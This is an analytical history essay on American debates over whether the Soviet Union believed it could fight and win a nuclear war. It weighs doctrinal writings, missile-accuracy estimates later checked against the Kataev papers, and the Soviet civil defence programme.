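Pipes argued that in the United States, scientists and civilian strategists had worked out nuclear strategy and had concluded that the bomb made war between great powers pointless. In the Soviet Union, he argued, professional officers had kept control of the subject and had fitted the bomb into their existing theory of war.

That theory came from Clausewitz, and Soviet officers had learned it through Lenin. According to Pipes, they believed that a nuclear war would have political aims like any other war, so one side could achieve its aims and win.

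Pipes also argued that the Soviet government would have a higher threshold for "unacceptable" damage than an American government would, because of the losses its country had already survived. About 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and he put the total since 1914, including famines and purges, at perhaps 60 million. He estimated that the larger Soviet population of the 1970s could lose 30 million people and be no worse off, in proportion, than in 1945.

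Finally, Pipes argued that Soviet officers had rejected mutual assured destruction and the idea that a country should leave its people exposed to reassure its enemy. They wrote about striking first when war was coming, aiming at the enemy's weapons, having more weapons than the enemy, using all the armed services together and protecting the home front. Pipes concluded from this that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war.

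Pipes clarified what he meant by winning in a 1979 letter to the New York Review of Books. He denied having argued that Soviet leaders were planning a war or were "confident of winning it". He wrote that they did not want war but prudently assumed that one might come, and that if it did, they meant to emerge with the smallest possible losses and their political system intact, "i.e. 'victorious'".

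This is a much weaker claim than the title of his article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". A government can try to minimize its losses and still expect them to be appalling. The definition also leaves out how the enemy fares. If the Soviet political system survived in a few provinces and the United States recovered faster, Moscow would have been "victorious" in Pipes's sense despite losing the contest with its rival.

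His use of past losses is also open to doubt. The Soviet Union suffered its wartime deaths over four years, while factories in the Urals kept producing and the United States sent food and trucks. A nuclear war would kill as many people in days, wreck the factories and leave no ally able to help. Fritz Ermarth drew the opposite lesson from the same history, though neither man could show which lesson the Politburo had drawn. Ermarth suspected that, after what Russians had been through in that century, the human side of a nuclear catastrophe was "more real to Russians, high and low, than to Americans".

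The premise about Clausewitz has a different weakness. FitzGerald explains that Soviet writers distinguished between war as a "continuation" of politics and war as an "instrument" of it. A nuclear war would be a continuation of politics because governments would be fighting for aims they already had, but it would be a usable instrument only if fighting would achieve those aims. One Soviet general complained that people were confusing the social character of a war with its destructive consequences. In 1984 a Colonel Dmitriyev wrote that a nuclear war would continue the aggressive policies of the imperialists but could not be "an effective instrument" of them.

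Dmitriyev wrote after the official line had changed, so he is poor evidence of Soviet thinking in 1977. But the distinction damages Pipes's argument for any period, because an officer could repeat Lenin's formula, as Soviet officers had to, and still think that a nuclear war would ruin everyone who fought it.

### Garthoff's answer

Garthoff published his reply in *International Security* in the summer of 1978. He had gone through *Military Thought* for the years when Moscow was forming its arms control policy. FitzGerald quotes his finding that the journal contained "a number of very clear and explicit endorsements" of mutual deterrence by influential military leaders.

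These officers wrote, without using American terms, that each side could strike back hard enough to devastate an attacker, whatever the attacker did first. The American idea of assured destruction was more exact. In the 1960s the Pentagon had defined it as the ability to destroy about a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Garthoff thought the Soviet concept was broader because it required retaliation that no rational attacker would accept, and did not imply that losses below some percentage would be tolerable.

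This evidence was a problem for Pipes because his panel had assumed that Communists were sincere when they addressed internal audiences. By that standard, an article in *Military Thought* that endorsed mutual deterrence should have counted for more than a victory slogan in a book sold to the public.

Garthoff also argued that officers ordered to prepare for a war have to plan to win it, whatever the politicians believe. The manuals Pipes relied on dealt with war after deterrence had failed, so they had to describe fighting and victory. On this view, an officer could believe that a nuclear war would be a disaster and still plan for his division to cross the Rhine during one.

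His evidence was also incomplete. "A number of" endorsements could mean five articles or fifty, and the journal that printed them also printed articles on how to fight a nuclear war. Quotations can prove that Soviet officers were free to endorse mutual deterrence, but not that most of them did. To show that, someone would have had to take every article on the subject over several years and count the positions, including those of officers who avoided the question.

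In 1982 the two men debated the question again in Strategic Review, an American defence journal, and Pipes did not change his mind. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986), he said that Soviet spending on defences showed that "they don't believe in mutual assured destruction". He also said that both sides knew how destructive the weapons were and needed no treaty to stop them shooting at each other.

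Much of the disagreement comes from using "accepting" mutual deterrence in two senses. A person can accept it as a fact and still dislike it and spend money to escape it. The officers Garthoff cited accepted that an attacker would suffer devastating retaliation, while those Pipes cited refused to treat mutual deterrence as a good arrangement that their country should help preserve. The same officer could have written both kinds of article. The estimate of January 1977 had already drawn this distinction.

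In the 1960s, Soviet officers disagreed about whether their country could escape destruction in a nuclear war. FitzGerald describes one school of writers, named after its member Nikolskii, who held that nuclear war had "negated itself". They argued that no defence against nuclear weapons was possible, so the destruction would be universal and victory would be meaningless. From late 1965 a rival school gained ground. General Bochkarev denied that victory was impossible, and Colonel Rybkin wrote that new weapons might one day be "capable of reliably parrying an opponent's nuclear strikes".

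Rybkin's argument about victory was thus partly a prediction that someone would invent a defence. An officer could share his hope without thinking that the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war at the time. FitzGerald believes that Rybkin's school prevailed in the planning of Soviet forces until the late 1970s. Yet in 1972, during that period, Moscow signed a treaty restricting the defences on which this hope depended.

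In the 1986 interview, Pipes said that Soviet leaders had resisted limits until Congress voted to fund an American system, and had then agreed to the treaty because American technology was more advanced. If so, they still wanted a defence but signed because they expected to lose a race to build one. But a government that expects to lose that race has little reason to believe it will soon be safe from nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that former Soviet officials later said Moscow had accepted a deterrent role for nuclear forces by the late 1960s.

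### Deterring by preparing to fight

Ermarth was tired of three schools that, in his words, kept "arguing past each other". One claimed that the Soviets thought like Americans, whatever they said. Another claimed that Soviet statements did not matter. A third took the statements at face value and concluded that the Soviets wanted superiority. Ermarth and Benjamin Lambeth took Soviet doctrine seriously without treating it as a plan of conquest. Both thought Moscow wanted to deter a nuclear war by being visibly able to fight one.

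In *Soviet Strategic Conduct and the Prospects for Stability* (1980), Lambeth objected to contrasting American "deterrence" with Soviet "war fighting" as if the two sides had opposite goals, a habit he found mainly among conservatives. He thought both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war but disagreed about how. In his account, Americans were content to rely on Soviet leaders being rational at the brink of war, while the Soviets did not want to stake their survival on American leaders being rational.

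He quoted a Soviet writer of the mid-1960s, considered a moderate, who complained that a state relying only on mutual deterrence depends on "the good will and designs of the other side". This is a reasonable objection to mutual assured destruction, and a person can make it without believing that a nuclear war could be won.

Moscow's view clashed with the American concept of stability. American theorists considered the nuclear balance stable if neither side could disarm the other and both knew it, because then neither would gain by shooting first in a crisis. That was their reason for keeping both sides vulnerable. Soviet planners saw no reason to leave their country open to attack. When they built accurate missiles and shelters, they thought they were strengthening deterrence, but Americans thought the buildup undermined stability.

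The two approaches also led to different views of how many weapons were enough. An American planner could work out how many warheads would destroy a given share of Soviet industry, add a margin for failures and stop. Lambeth found no such stopping point in Soviet planning, which was limited instead by the country's technology and resources, what the United States would tolerate and the treaties Moscow had signed. According to the 1985 conference draft, Soviet planners judged their forces by how they would perform in a real war, and since nobody could be sure of that, they were never satisfied. They regarded what Americans called worst-case planning as realistic.

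If Ermarth and Lambeth were right, fear and an open-ended standard would have produced a large Soviet build-up even without much confidence in victory. But both men argued more than this. Ermarth wrote that the Soviet system had decided it "had to believe" in some form of survival and victory. Otherwise it would have had to accept that an invention and the whim of a doomed opponent could keep history from taking the course Marx had foretold, and its officers would have become pacifist and defeatist. He thought that as Soviet forces grew, this belief, which had been mostly an ideological requirement, became more plausible as strategy, and that Soviet leaders possibly believed they could survive and win under favourable conditions.

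Lambeth went further in 1980, writing of the Soviets' "abiding belief in the plausibility" of a recognisable victory. He offered little evidence that this was what the leaders themselves expected and not just a standard their officers had to plan for. His argument that Moscow deterred by preparing to fight is sound without that claim.

### Ogarkov on victory, read four ways

Hawks liked to quote a passage on victory from Ogarkov's encyclopaedia article. He wrote that if the imperialists forced a nuclear war on the Soviet Union, it and its allies would have certain advantages, because their aims would be just and their social system was more advanced. These advantages, he argued, created objective possibilities of victory, but the country and its armed forces had to prepare thoroughly and in good time to realise them.

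The passage may simply record what Ogarkov believed. He was the country's senior professional soldier, and he did not boast. He wrote of possibilities that depended on hard preparation, as someone might who judged the problem difficult but soluble. His reasons are odd, though, because just aims do not stop warheads. An officer who had calculated that his side could win would have pointed to how many missiles, factories and people would survive. But secrecy would have kept such figures out of an open encyclopaedia, so their absence is only weak evidence against this reading.

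The same words could also reflect the demands of his job. A chief of the General Staff had to prepare for nuclear war, and he could hardly ask for money and effort while saying they would make no difference. The passage ends with a demand for timely preparation, the part that would have mattered most to a ministry drawing up budgets. Some Western analysts thought Soviet doctrine as a whole owed more to budget fights than to any real expectation about war. Lambeth reported their view but had more sympathy with people who took the writings seriously.

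Ogarkov could have based the passage on ideology alone, without calculating whether victory was likely. Marxism-Leninism taught that socialism would outlast capitalism, and a marshal writing in an official encyclopaedia was not free to conclude that nuclear war might prove otherwise. The term "objective possibility" also fits this reading. In Soviet philosophy it means something that conditions permit but people must bring about, so using it did not commit him to any estimate of the odds.

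Or he may have wanted to raise his readers' morale, as the doves in The Christian Science Monitor's survey said of the manuals. An encyclopaedia probably wouldn't inspire conscripts, but officers used it too, and they needed some reason to think their training had a point. Ermarth's remark about defeatism suggests that the defenders of official doctrine worried about morale throughout the military effort, not only in the ranks.

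All four motives could have been at work at once. Ogarkov would probably have written something similar whether or not he expected to win, so his writing should hardly change an analyst's estimate of whether he did.

Other evidence could distinguish between these readings. If Ogarkov believed that the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war, the General Staff's secret studies should have shown the country still functioning afterward, and he should have told the Politburo so. This reading was the hardest to test because Americans had no access to such papers in 1979. If he wrote out of professional duty, officers of other nuclear powers should have written in much the same way, even in countries whose governments thought nuclear war suicidal. American war plans and manuals could have been compared with his writings.

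The ideological reading depends on whether a Soviet author could deny in print that victory was possible. Nikolskii did so in 1970, five years after his opponents had gained the upper hand, in a book that repeated his claim that nuclear war had negated itself. So not every author had to affirm that victory was possible, though a chief of the General Staff surely had less freedom than a theorist.

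Comparing texts written for different readers can help show whether promises of victory were meant to raise morale. If such promises filled the pamphlets for soldiers but were rarer in the secret journals, they were probably meant to encourage the troops. *The Voroshilov Lectures*, a collection of General Staff Academy teaching materials compiled by Ghulam Dastagir Wardak, falls between the two. The materials were meant for officers training for high command, who needed accurate instruction but also had to believe in their work.

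In 1983 Ogarkov wrote in the army newspaper that only "suicides" could gamble on a nuclear first strike, since the victim would always have enough weapons left to inflict unacceptable damage. In a 1985 book he went further and described a break in earlier views "even on the possibility of waging war at all" with nuclear weapons. The book reused much of his 1978 and 1982 texts word for word. FitzGerald compared it with them and found that he had cut sentences on how each new defence prompted better nuclear missiles and added a passage suggesting that war itself might one day die out.

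Such edits are better evidence than a single quotation, because an author who has repeated a paragraph for years usually has a reason to change it. But the reason may not have been a change of belief. FitzGerald also shows that Ogarkov had been pressing for advanced conventional weapons, and he helped his case by playing down the military value of nuclear ones. The 1985 conference draft suggests that he probably also had Western readers in mind in a well-known 1984 interview. Doves therefore needed to be as cautious in quoting his later statements as hawks did in quoting the passage on victory.

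### From the authors to the leaders

Officers who wrote sincerely were still not members of the Politburo, but their writings could matter to the leaders, who had few other advisers on nuclear war. Ermarth noted that the military and a small part of the political leadership monopolised the subject, and that outsiders could compete for resources but not seriously challenge the group's judgements. Lambeth traced the continuous drafting of doctrine to theorists in the military academies, the armed forces' political administration and the General Staff's operations directorate, the same circles that produced much of the literature. In a crisis, a general secretary would have had to choose among options these men had prepared. Their writings are therefore good evidence of what those options were likely to be, but weaker evidence of which one he would have chosen.

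The doves dismissed the manuals too quickly on this point. A leader who privately thought nuclear war suicidal would still have been more dangerous than his opinions suggested if his only detailed plans called for striking first.

The American case shows how misleading it can be to infer leaders' beliefs from texts. Ermarth divided American policy into public debate, weapons buying and war planning, each with its own participants and rules. In public, American officials said they did not want the ability to destroy Soviet silos because it would be destabilising. Meanwhile, weapons designers worked on more accurate missiles, and war planners were already aiming at silos. Even with complete sets of American speeches and war plans, a Soviet analyst could not have predicted what a president would do in a nuclear crisis. He would not have learned about the missile work or the targeting from the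 speeches, or how strongly many American officials believed in restraint from the war plans.

Lambeth thought that Soviet doctrine could reveal a good deal about the leadership's general outlook, including what it thought deterrence required and what the armed forces would have to do if deterrence failed. But he warned that doctrine could dangerously mislead anyone who read it as a "master plan" of Soviet goals. The 1985 draft advises analysts to rely more on what the Soviet military did than on what Soviet officials said about doctrine.

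## Missiles and silos as evidence of intent

In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy land-based missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. Pavel Podvig writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that by the middle of the decade the force was growing by about 500 warheads a year. Soviet engineers were also making the missiles more accurate and strengthening the silos against nearby nuclear explosions.

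Many Americans saw a single plan behind all this. Accuracy hardly matters against a city, but a warhead has to land within a few hundred metres of a concrete silo to destroy the missile inside. With more warheads, Moscow could aim two at every American silo and still hold missiles in reserve. Stronger silos would protect that reserve from American retaliation. Members of the Committee on the Present Danger argued that the programme proved Moscow wanted a first-strike capability. The January 1977 estimate was more guarded about motives, but it too noted that the build-up had not slowed after the Soviet Union caught up.

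A government that feared an American first strike would also have wanted strong silos and multiple warheads. If 300 of its missiles survived the attack, they could hit 300 targets with one warhead each, or 2,400 with eight each. Accuracy is harder to explain this way, because retaliation against cities does not need it. So the case for a Soviet first-strike plan depended heavily on how accurate the missiles were.

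### The window of vulnerability

In 1976 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Team B, argued that the Soviet Union was ahead in "residual potential", the total throw weight (the load missiles can carry) that each side would have left after a first attack. Over the next few years this argument developed into the fear of a "window of vulnerability".

A common version held that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of their 1,400. The number 210 fits the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. Each could carry ten warheads, so 210 of them could deliver 2,100, or two for each of roughly 1,050 American silos. That would leave the United States with about 100 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with nearly 1,200.

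The president would still have submarines and bombers, but the submarines' missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so he could not use them to eliminate the Soviet reserve. He could attack Soviet cities, knowing that Moscow would then destroy American ones. Critics of SALT II feared that he would give in, and that Soviet leaders who foresaw this would take greater risks abroad without having to launch a missile. The critics expected the danger to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived in the second half of the decade.

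In 1978 the agencies forecast that in 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minutemen, the main American land-based missiles, would survive a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo. They expected about 670 of some 1,250 Soviet silos to survive a similar American attack.

These figures left out most of the American force. In 1980 the same agencies estimated that the submarines and bombers could destroy "more than 70 percent of the Soviet economic value" without the Minuteman missiles. The Soviet strike would itself have caused 20 to 40 million civilian casualties, according to *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983). The argument therefore required Soviet leaders to trust that an American president would then compare the remaining missiles and decide not to retaliate with the submarines and bombers.

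### What 120 metres was worth

Analysts estimated how many silos would survive from two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half of a missile's warheads land, so a smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the formula for the chance P that one warhead destroys its target:

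P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50 percent, by the definition of CEP. If it is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the chance rises to 94 percent. The formula assumes that the misses scatter evenly in all directions around the silo.

Analysts generally estimated that a Minuteman silo could withstand a blast pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a half-megaton warhead, the size carried by the most accurate Soviet missiles, would produce that pressure out to roughly 300 metres. They assumed that half of those missiles' warheads would land within 250 metres of their target, a distance known as the circular error probable (CEP), in line with American estimates at the time.

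At that accuracy, the ratio of the two distances is 1.2. The silo's chance of surviving one warhead is 0.5 to the power 1.44 (1.2 squared), which is 0.37, or 37 percent. Its chance of surviving two is 0.37 squared, or about 14 percent. Podvig later found a CEP of 370 metres for the improved SS-18. At that CEP, the chances are 63 percent for one warhead and 40 percent for two.

Bunn and Tsipis thought 75 percent was a plausible reliability for Soviet missiles. The table uses their lethal radius and reliability for both accuracies.

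| | CEP of 250 m | CEP of 370 m |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one reliable warhead destroys a silo | 63% | 37% |
| Chance that two reliable warheads destroy it | 86% | 60% |
| The same two warheads at 75% reliability | 72% | 47% |
| Minutemen left out of 1,000, at 75% reliability | about 280 | about 530 |

Misjudging the CEP by 120 metres, on a flight of up to 10,000 kilometres, thus nearly doubles the number of surviving missiles. The error matters so much because the CEP was close to the lethal radius. With far more accurate missiles, the same proportional error would hardly have mattered. If analysts had estimated a CEP of 125 metres and the true figure had been 185, two reliable warheads per silo would still have destroyed about 97 percent of the silos. Americans were arguing about Soviet intentions at a stage of missile development when a modest mistake about accuracy could change the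 answer.

Bunn and Tsipis accepted the estimate of 250 metres and still thought the danger exaggerated. They began with the 72 percent in the table and made each assumption in turn less favourable to the attacker. If the CEP proved 10 percent larger in war than in tests, the attack would destroy 66 percent of the silos. If the silos were 20 percent stronger than expected, it would destroy 68 percent. No country had ever exposed a missile silo to a nuclear explosion, so Soviet planners could not have checked their estimate of the silos' strength.

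The attacking warheads would also have interfered with one another, a problem that planners called "fratricide". The first explosions would have thrown up enough dust and debris to wreck or deflect warheads arriving soon afterwards. If the attackers had waited several minutes for the larger particles to fall, the Americans might have launched their surviving missiles in the meantime. Even without such launches, the attack would have destroyed only 45 percent of the silos if all the technical assumptions were unfavourable to the attacker.

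Bunn and Tsipis thought one could realistically say only that such an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the American land-based missiles. This uncertainty is a good argument against a confident first strike but a weaker one against preemption, since leaders who believed that American missiles were about to launch might have preferred destroying half of them to destroying none.

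### The Scowcroft Commission

Reagan announced in October 1981 that he would build the MX missile, but TIME's *Closing a Window, Slowly* reported serious doubts about whether his programme would close the "window of vulnerability". Nobody had found a politically acceptable way to base the MX so that it would survive a Soviet attack. In January 1983 Reagan gave the problem to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft.

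In their report that April, the commissioners accepted that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all the American silos with only part of their force, but argued that Moscow could not also catch the bombers on the ground. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach the bomber bases quickly, while missiles from the Soviet Union took about half an hour to reach the silos. If Moscow fired both at once, nuclear weapons would explode on the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before any reached the silos, and the president could launch the Minutemen in that time. If Moscow delayed the submarine missiles so that both landed together, the Americans would detect the first launches and most of the bombers on alert would take off.

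The commission had therefore dealt with the vulnerability of the silos without disputing the estimates of Soviet accuracy. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos. Reagan endorsed the plan on 19 April and proposed 100 missiles, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his address. Each MX would carry ten warheads, making it a more tempting target than the missile it replaced. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 of the MX force's 1,000 warheads, even under conditions unfavourable to the attacker. For the longer term, the commissioners wanted a small missile with one warhead, so that an attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy one.

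The commissioners called the Soviet build-up "well in excess of any military requirement for defense". But they wrote that the programmes did not "in and of themselves" indicate plans to start a nuclear war, and they worried more that Soviet leaders might use a visible advantage to apply pressure in a crisis. This was more careful than inferring a planned first strike from accurate missiles, but it still assumed that the missiles were as accurate as American intelligence believed.

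### What the Kataev papers contained

From 1974 to 1990, the engineer Vitalii Kataev advised the Central Committee secretary responsible for the defence industry. He kept copies of official documents and his own notes on Soviet weapons programmes. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists 20 boxes of material from 1966 to 2001 at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Podvig used the papers to compare American estimates with Soviet figures.

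American analysts had believed that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles, which Moscow began testing in October 1977, would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. The papers include flight-test results for the improved SS-17, the smallest of the three main multiple-warhead missiles. Half of its warheads landed within about 400 metres of the target, and the improved SS-18 and SS-19 performed similarly. From these tests, Soviet military planners put the missiles' accuracy at 350 to 400 metres.

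Soviet engineers recorded the maximum error, so Podvig divided their figures by 2.3 to get the CEP. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while wartime flights would have covered 8,000 to 9,000, so the missiles would probably have been somewhat less accurate in war. American intelligence eventually moved towards the Soviet figures on its own, changing its estimate for the improved SS-19 from about 220 metres to about 390 in 1985.

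The mistake seems to have begun as a forecast. In 1974 the agencies agreed that the first multiple-warhead missiles had a CEP no better than about 470 metres, and thought that the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve 280. When improved missiles appeared in 1977, analysts apparently thought the next generation had arrived early, and assumed the missiles had roughly the accuracy predicted for it. The Soviets decided to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres only in 1983, and deployed them in about 1988.

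Team B's panel on missile accuracy contributed to the mistake. It challenged the CEP figure of 470 metres, and although the agencies at first resisted, their estimates after 1976 generally assumed about 400. Podvig thinks this revision made little difference by itself. In the half-megaton example, it would raise the share of silos that two reliable warheads destroy from 43 to 54 percent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence credited Team B with valid criticisms, particularly on technical questions, but this revision made the estimate worse. Kataev's papers give a CEP of 650 to 700 metres for those first missiles, so even the 470-metre figure had overstated their accuracy.

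In their estimate for 1981, the agencies stated that Soviet missiles could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos with two warheads each, and would be able to destroy about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. Podvig recalculated the results using the Soviet accuracies, warhead sizes and missile numbers. He assumed that silos failed at 1,500 psi, that missiles were 85 percent reliable and that incoming warheads did not destroy one another, all of which favour the attacker more than Bunn and Tsipis's assumptions. Even so, he found that the Soviet force in 1991 barely had the capability that the agencies had reported a decade earlier.

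Podvig also writes that the force "never" had the capability to destroy most of the Minutemen, which is hard to reconcile with his own result for 1991. Being able to destroy about half of them in the mid-1980s was a serious threat, though far from a disarming one.

The Americans had also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. In 1979 about 41 percent of the 1,398 silos could withstand no more than 150 psi, and most of those could withstand only 30. Another 24 percent could withstand 1,500 psi, the highest Soviet standard but still below the usual figure for Minuteman silos. By 1985 that share had risen to 31 percent. Podvig contrasts these figures with American estimates of 5,000 psi and even 15,000 to 25,000. Researchers later derived those estimates from a NATO list of targets, so they may not match what the estimators used in the 1970s. But the agencies' forecasts erred in the same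 direction. In 1978 they believed that about 650 Soviet silo-based missiles could survive an American first strike, while Podvig calculates that about 300 could have been available for retaliation in 1979.

Kataev's papers are one official's collection, and Podvig took almost all of his figures on missile numbers, accuracy and silos from a single document in it. Kataev worked on weapons production, so he was well placed to know what the missiles could do, but he probably knew less about how the General Staff meant to use them. Nobody can tell what he left out. The accuracy figures are still fairly credible, since weapons designers reporting to their superiors had more reason to exaggerate accuracy than to understate it, and the American revision of 1985 supports them.

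### The "small civil war"

The build-up came out of a debate in the late 1960s and early 1970s that Soviet insiders called the "small civil war". Military, industrial and political leaders disagreed over whether to keep relying on the missiles of the 1960s or replace them with ones that could survive an attack. The older missiles stood in silos that would fail at a blast pressure of about 30 psi. By Bunn and Tsipis's figures, a half-megaton explosion produces 40 psi at 1,400 metres, so even an inaccurate American warhead could have destroyed one of these missiles, which made them useful mainly if the Soviet Union fired first.

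The Soviet leadership chose missiles with multiple warheads in stronger silos so that it could strike back after an attack. If Podvig's account is right, the programme that many Americans took for first-strike preparation began as an attempt to stop depending on striking first. His evidence on the debate is weaker than his evidence on missile accuracy, because he relies mainly on later histories and his 2002 interviews with two former officials, who might have remembered the decision as more defensive than it was.

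The choice of missiles also reflected rivalry within the arms industry. Podvig writes that the leadership approved three new missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. Other former officials later testified that industry had driven the build-up. Americans who assumed that every new missile met a military need would have overestimated the programme's military purpose.

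According to Podvig, the plans from this debate called for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s and about the same number for the rest of the decade. American analysts, who expected steady growth, predicted in 1981 and 1982 that there would be about 10,000 by 1988. A fixed ceiling is hard to reconcile with Lambeth's view that Soviet planning had no natural stopping point. But with 6,200 warheads, Moscow could have aimed two at every American silo and kept about 4,000 in reserve, so the plan does not show that Soviet planners wanted only to retaliate.

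### Wanting what they could not build

The poor accuracy of Soviet missiles does not rule out the possibility that Soviet leaders wanted a force that could disarm the United States and failed to build one. Soviet engineers did work to improve accuracy, and Podvig accepts that this was a main goal of the missiles tested from 1977. Their CEP was little more than half that of the missiles they replaced, and the generation begun in 1983 improved it again. A government that wanted to be able to destroy silos would also have made these improvements.

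Podvig replies that the Soviets put more effort into surviving an attack. The guidance systems of 1970s missiles would let crews launch them two and a half to three minutes after a nuclear attack on the silo. In 1976 the leadership ordered a programme to protect missiles and warheads against radiation. Tests in the late 1970s showed that the electronics were the weak point, and engineers spent years redesigning the guidance systems around tougher but less reliable components. The government also built early-warning radars and command links meant to keep working under attack. Podvig bases his comparison on the number, scale and priority of the programmes, and gives no spending totals for either purpose.

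Podvig's best evidence about accuracy is a warhead that the Soviets developed in the late 1970s but did not finish. It used radar to guide itself to the target, which would have made their missiles much more accurate. Planners considered putting nineteen of these warheads on an SS-18-class missile. Engineers flight-tested the design from 1978 to 1980, and then the government shelved it. Podvig thinks it unlikely that a government seeking to destroy American silos would have shelved it.

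This would be more persuasive if anyone knew why the government shelved the warhead. It may not have worked well enough, or it may have cost too much. Work on a guided warhead also resumed in 1984, and tests of the new version began in 1990, though the Soviets never deployed it. The episode suggests that they had no urgent plan to destroy the Minutemen in the early 1980s, during the supposed window of vulnerability, but it does not show that they had lost interest in being able to do so.

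The mobile missiles are better evidence of intent. In 1969 the Soviets began developing the Temp-2S, a road-mobile missile, and planned to deploy about 260 by 1985. It proved unsatisfactory, and they agreed to give it up in the SALT II negotiations. They started the Topol, another road-mobile missile, in 1977 and began deploying it in 1985. From 1979 they also worked on a missile carried by train and, despite serious technical trouble, deployed an improved version in the late 1980s.

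Mobility would have added little to a Soviet surprise attack, because the attacker chooses the moment and can fire from silos before the enemy responds. It helps a government that expects to be struck first. Each Topol carried only one warhead, which also made the force inefficient for attacking silos. Podvig (2021) translated an undated note from Kataev's papers in favor of keeping mobile missiles. According to the Russian original, *Справка по ракетным комплексам мобильного базирования*, there were 243 road launchers and 24 rail launchers, but only 20 percent of the regiments were out on patrol or in field positions at any time. The rest stood at their permanent bases, where an American surprise attack could have caught many of them, so mobility gave the force much less protection than intended.

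The Soviet Union worked on mobile missiles for twenty years, which would have been strange if it was planning an unprovoked first strike. The work is easier to reconcile with a hope of fighting a nuclear war if one came, since a government with that aim would also want missiles that could survive the first exchange. Podvig concludes that Moscow had no plan for winning a nuclear war and could not have carried one out. His evidence about capability is strong, but records of missile tests and silo construction cannot show whether the General Staff had written such a plan.

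## Civil defence as evidence of intent

Accurate missiles could suggest that Soviet planners wanted to destroy American silos, but not that they expected their own country to survive the war. Civil defence, meaning shelters, evacuation and similar measures to protect people and industry from attack, seemed to be more direct evidence of that expectation. A government has good reason to protect its people if it expects to survive a nuclear war, but seems to have none if it has accepted mutual assured destruction.

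Even a government that dreads nuclear war may build shelters, so the hawks had to show that the Soviet programme could save enough people to make Soviet leaders more willing to risk war.

### The case made in 1976

Leon Gouré had studied Soviet civil defence since the early 1960s, first at RAND and later at the University of Miami. In *The Role of Civil Defense in Soviet Strategy* (1963), he wrote that the Soviet military thought a long nuclear war likely enough to justify investing in survival. In *Soviet Civil Defense Revisited, 1966-1969* (1969), he reported that cost had limited special shelters to workers in critical services. Everyone else would have to leave the cities, which required several days' warning.

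Gouré made a stronger claim in *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* (1976). He wrote that, according to Soviet doctrine, a preemptive strike, active defences and civil defence would together ensure the country's survival. Raymond Garthoff pointed out in a review that the Soviet civil defence chief whom Gouré quoted had promised much less. The chief had spoken only of an "objective" for the armed forces and of the "maximum weakening" of any blows that still landed. Gouré admitted that nobody could assess how well the system would work in a war.

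In November 1976, T. K. Jones, a Boeing manager who had spent three years on the American SALT delegation, told a congressional committee that about half of the American arsenal would survive a Soviet first strike. He said the surviving weapons could kill unprotected people by blast, heat and immediate radiation over at most 3 percent of Soviet territory. He estimated that about 98 percent of the Soviet population would live if the cities were evacuated before the war and the evacuees dug simple fallout shelters. He expected the Soviet economy to recover in two to four years and the American one in about twelve.

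The 3 percent is about 670,000 square kilometres, an area larger than France, and most evacuees would be near the cities they had left, not in Siberia. Jones said he allowed for this in his casualty calculation by assuming that weapons were aimed at the evacuation areas.

Boeing had also tested whether industry could survive an attack. Engineers packed machines in metal chips, covered them with soil and set off 500 tons of explosive nearby. A grinding machine withstood 200 psi with a slight dent, and a minibike started after being exposed to 600 psi. The tests showed that buried machines can survive. But a factory also needs electricity, transport and supplies, as a Pentagon official had partly conceded at the same hearing.

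Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, organised a study of Soviet civil defence called Project Red Fortress. George Bush thanked him for the study's contribution to a memorandum by the intelligence agencies (*Letter to Major General George J. Keegan, Jr.*, 1976). Keegan also briefed Team B. After retiring, he argued that the Soviet Union already had military superiority, and he blamed fifteen years of overly conservative intelligence estimates (Air Force Magazine, 1977).

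Team B called the Soviet civil defence effort "an unmistakable clue" to Soviet doctrine. In a report the CIA later released, the panel put the cost at about a billion dollars a year and said that Moscow aimed to keep casualties below 10 million. It cited a promise in a 1969 Soviet manual to hold losses to between 5 and 8 percent of the urban population, and added that analysts at the American bomber command thought this feasible.

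The panel also linked the programme to the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences. It thought Soviet leaders had given up on a race in missile defence but expected to win a contest in shelters and evacuation, where central control and a disciplined population would help them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) saw the treaty as evidence against the panel's view. In February 1977 it asked why a government that planned to threaten a nuclear war and survive it had agreed to leave its cities without missile defences.

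The dates fit Team B's explanation only partly. The CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969) traced the first increase in activity to the Party Congress of 1966, three years before the arms talks began. Only the second increase, after the Defence Ministry took direct control in 1971, came when Moscow could foresee a treaty.

### What the CIA counted

Team B was right that the agencies had neglected Soviet civil defence. The summary of their 1974 estimate dismissed it in one sentence, and Team B knew of no serious study supporting that judgement. The agencies later drew up a plan, since released by the CIA, to fill "major gaps" in their information. In July 1978 they published an unclassified paper based on a longer secret study.

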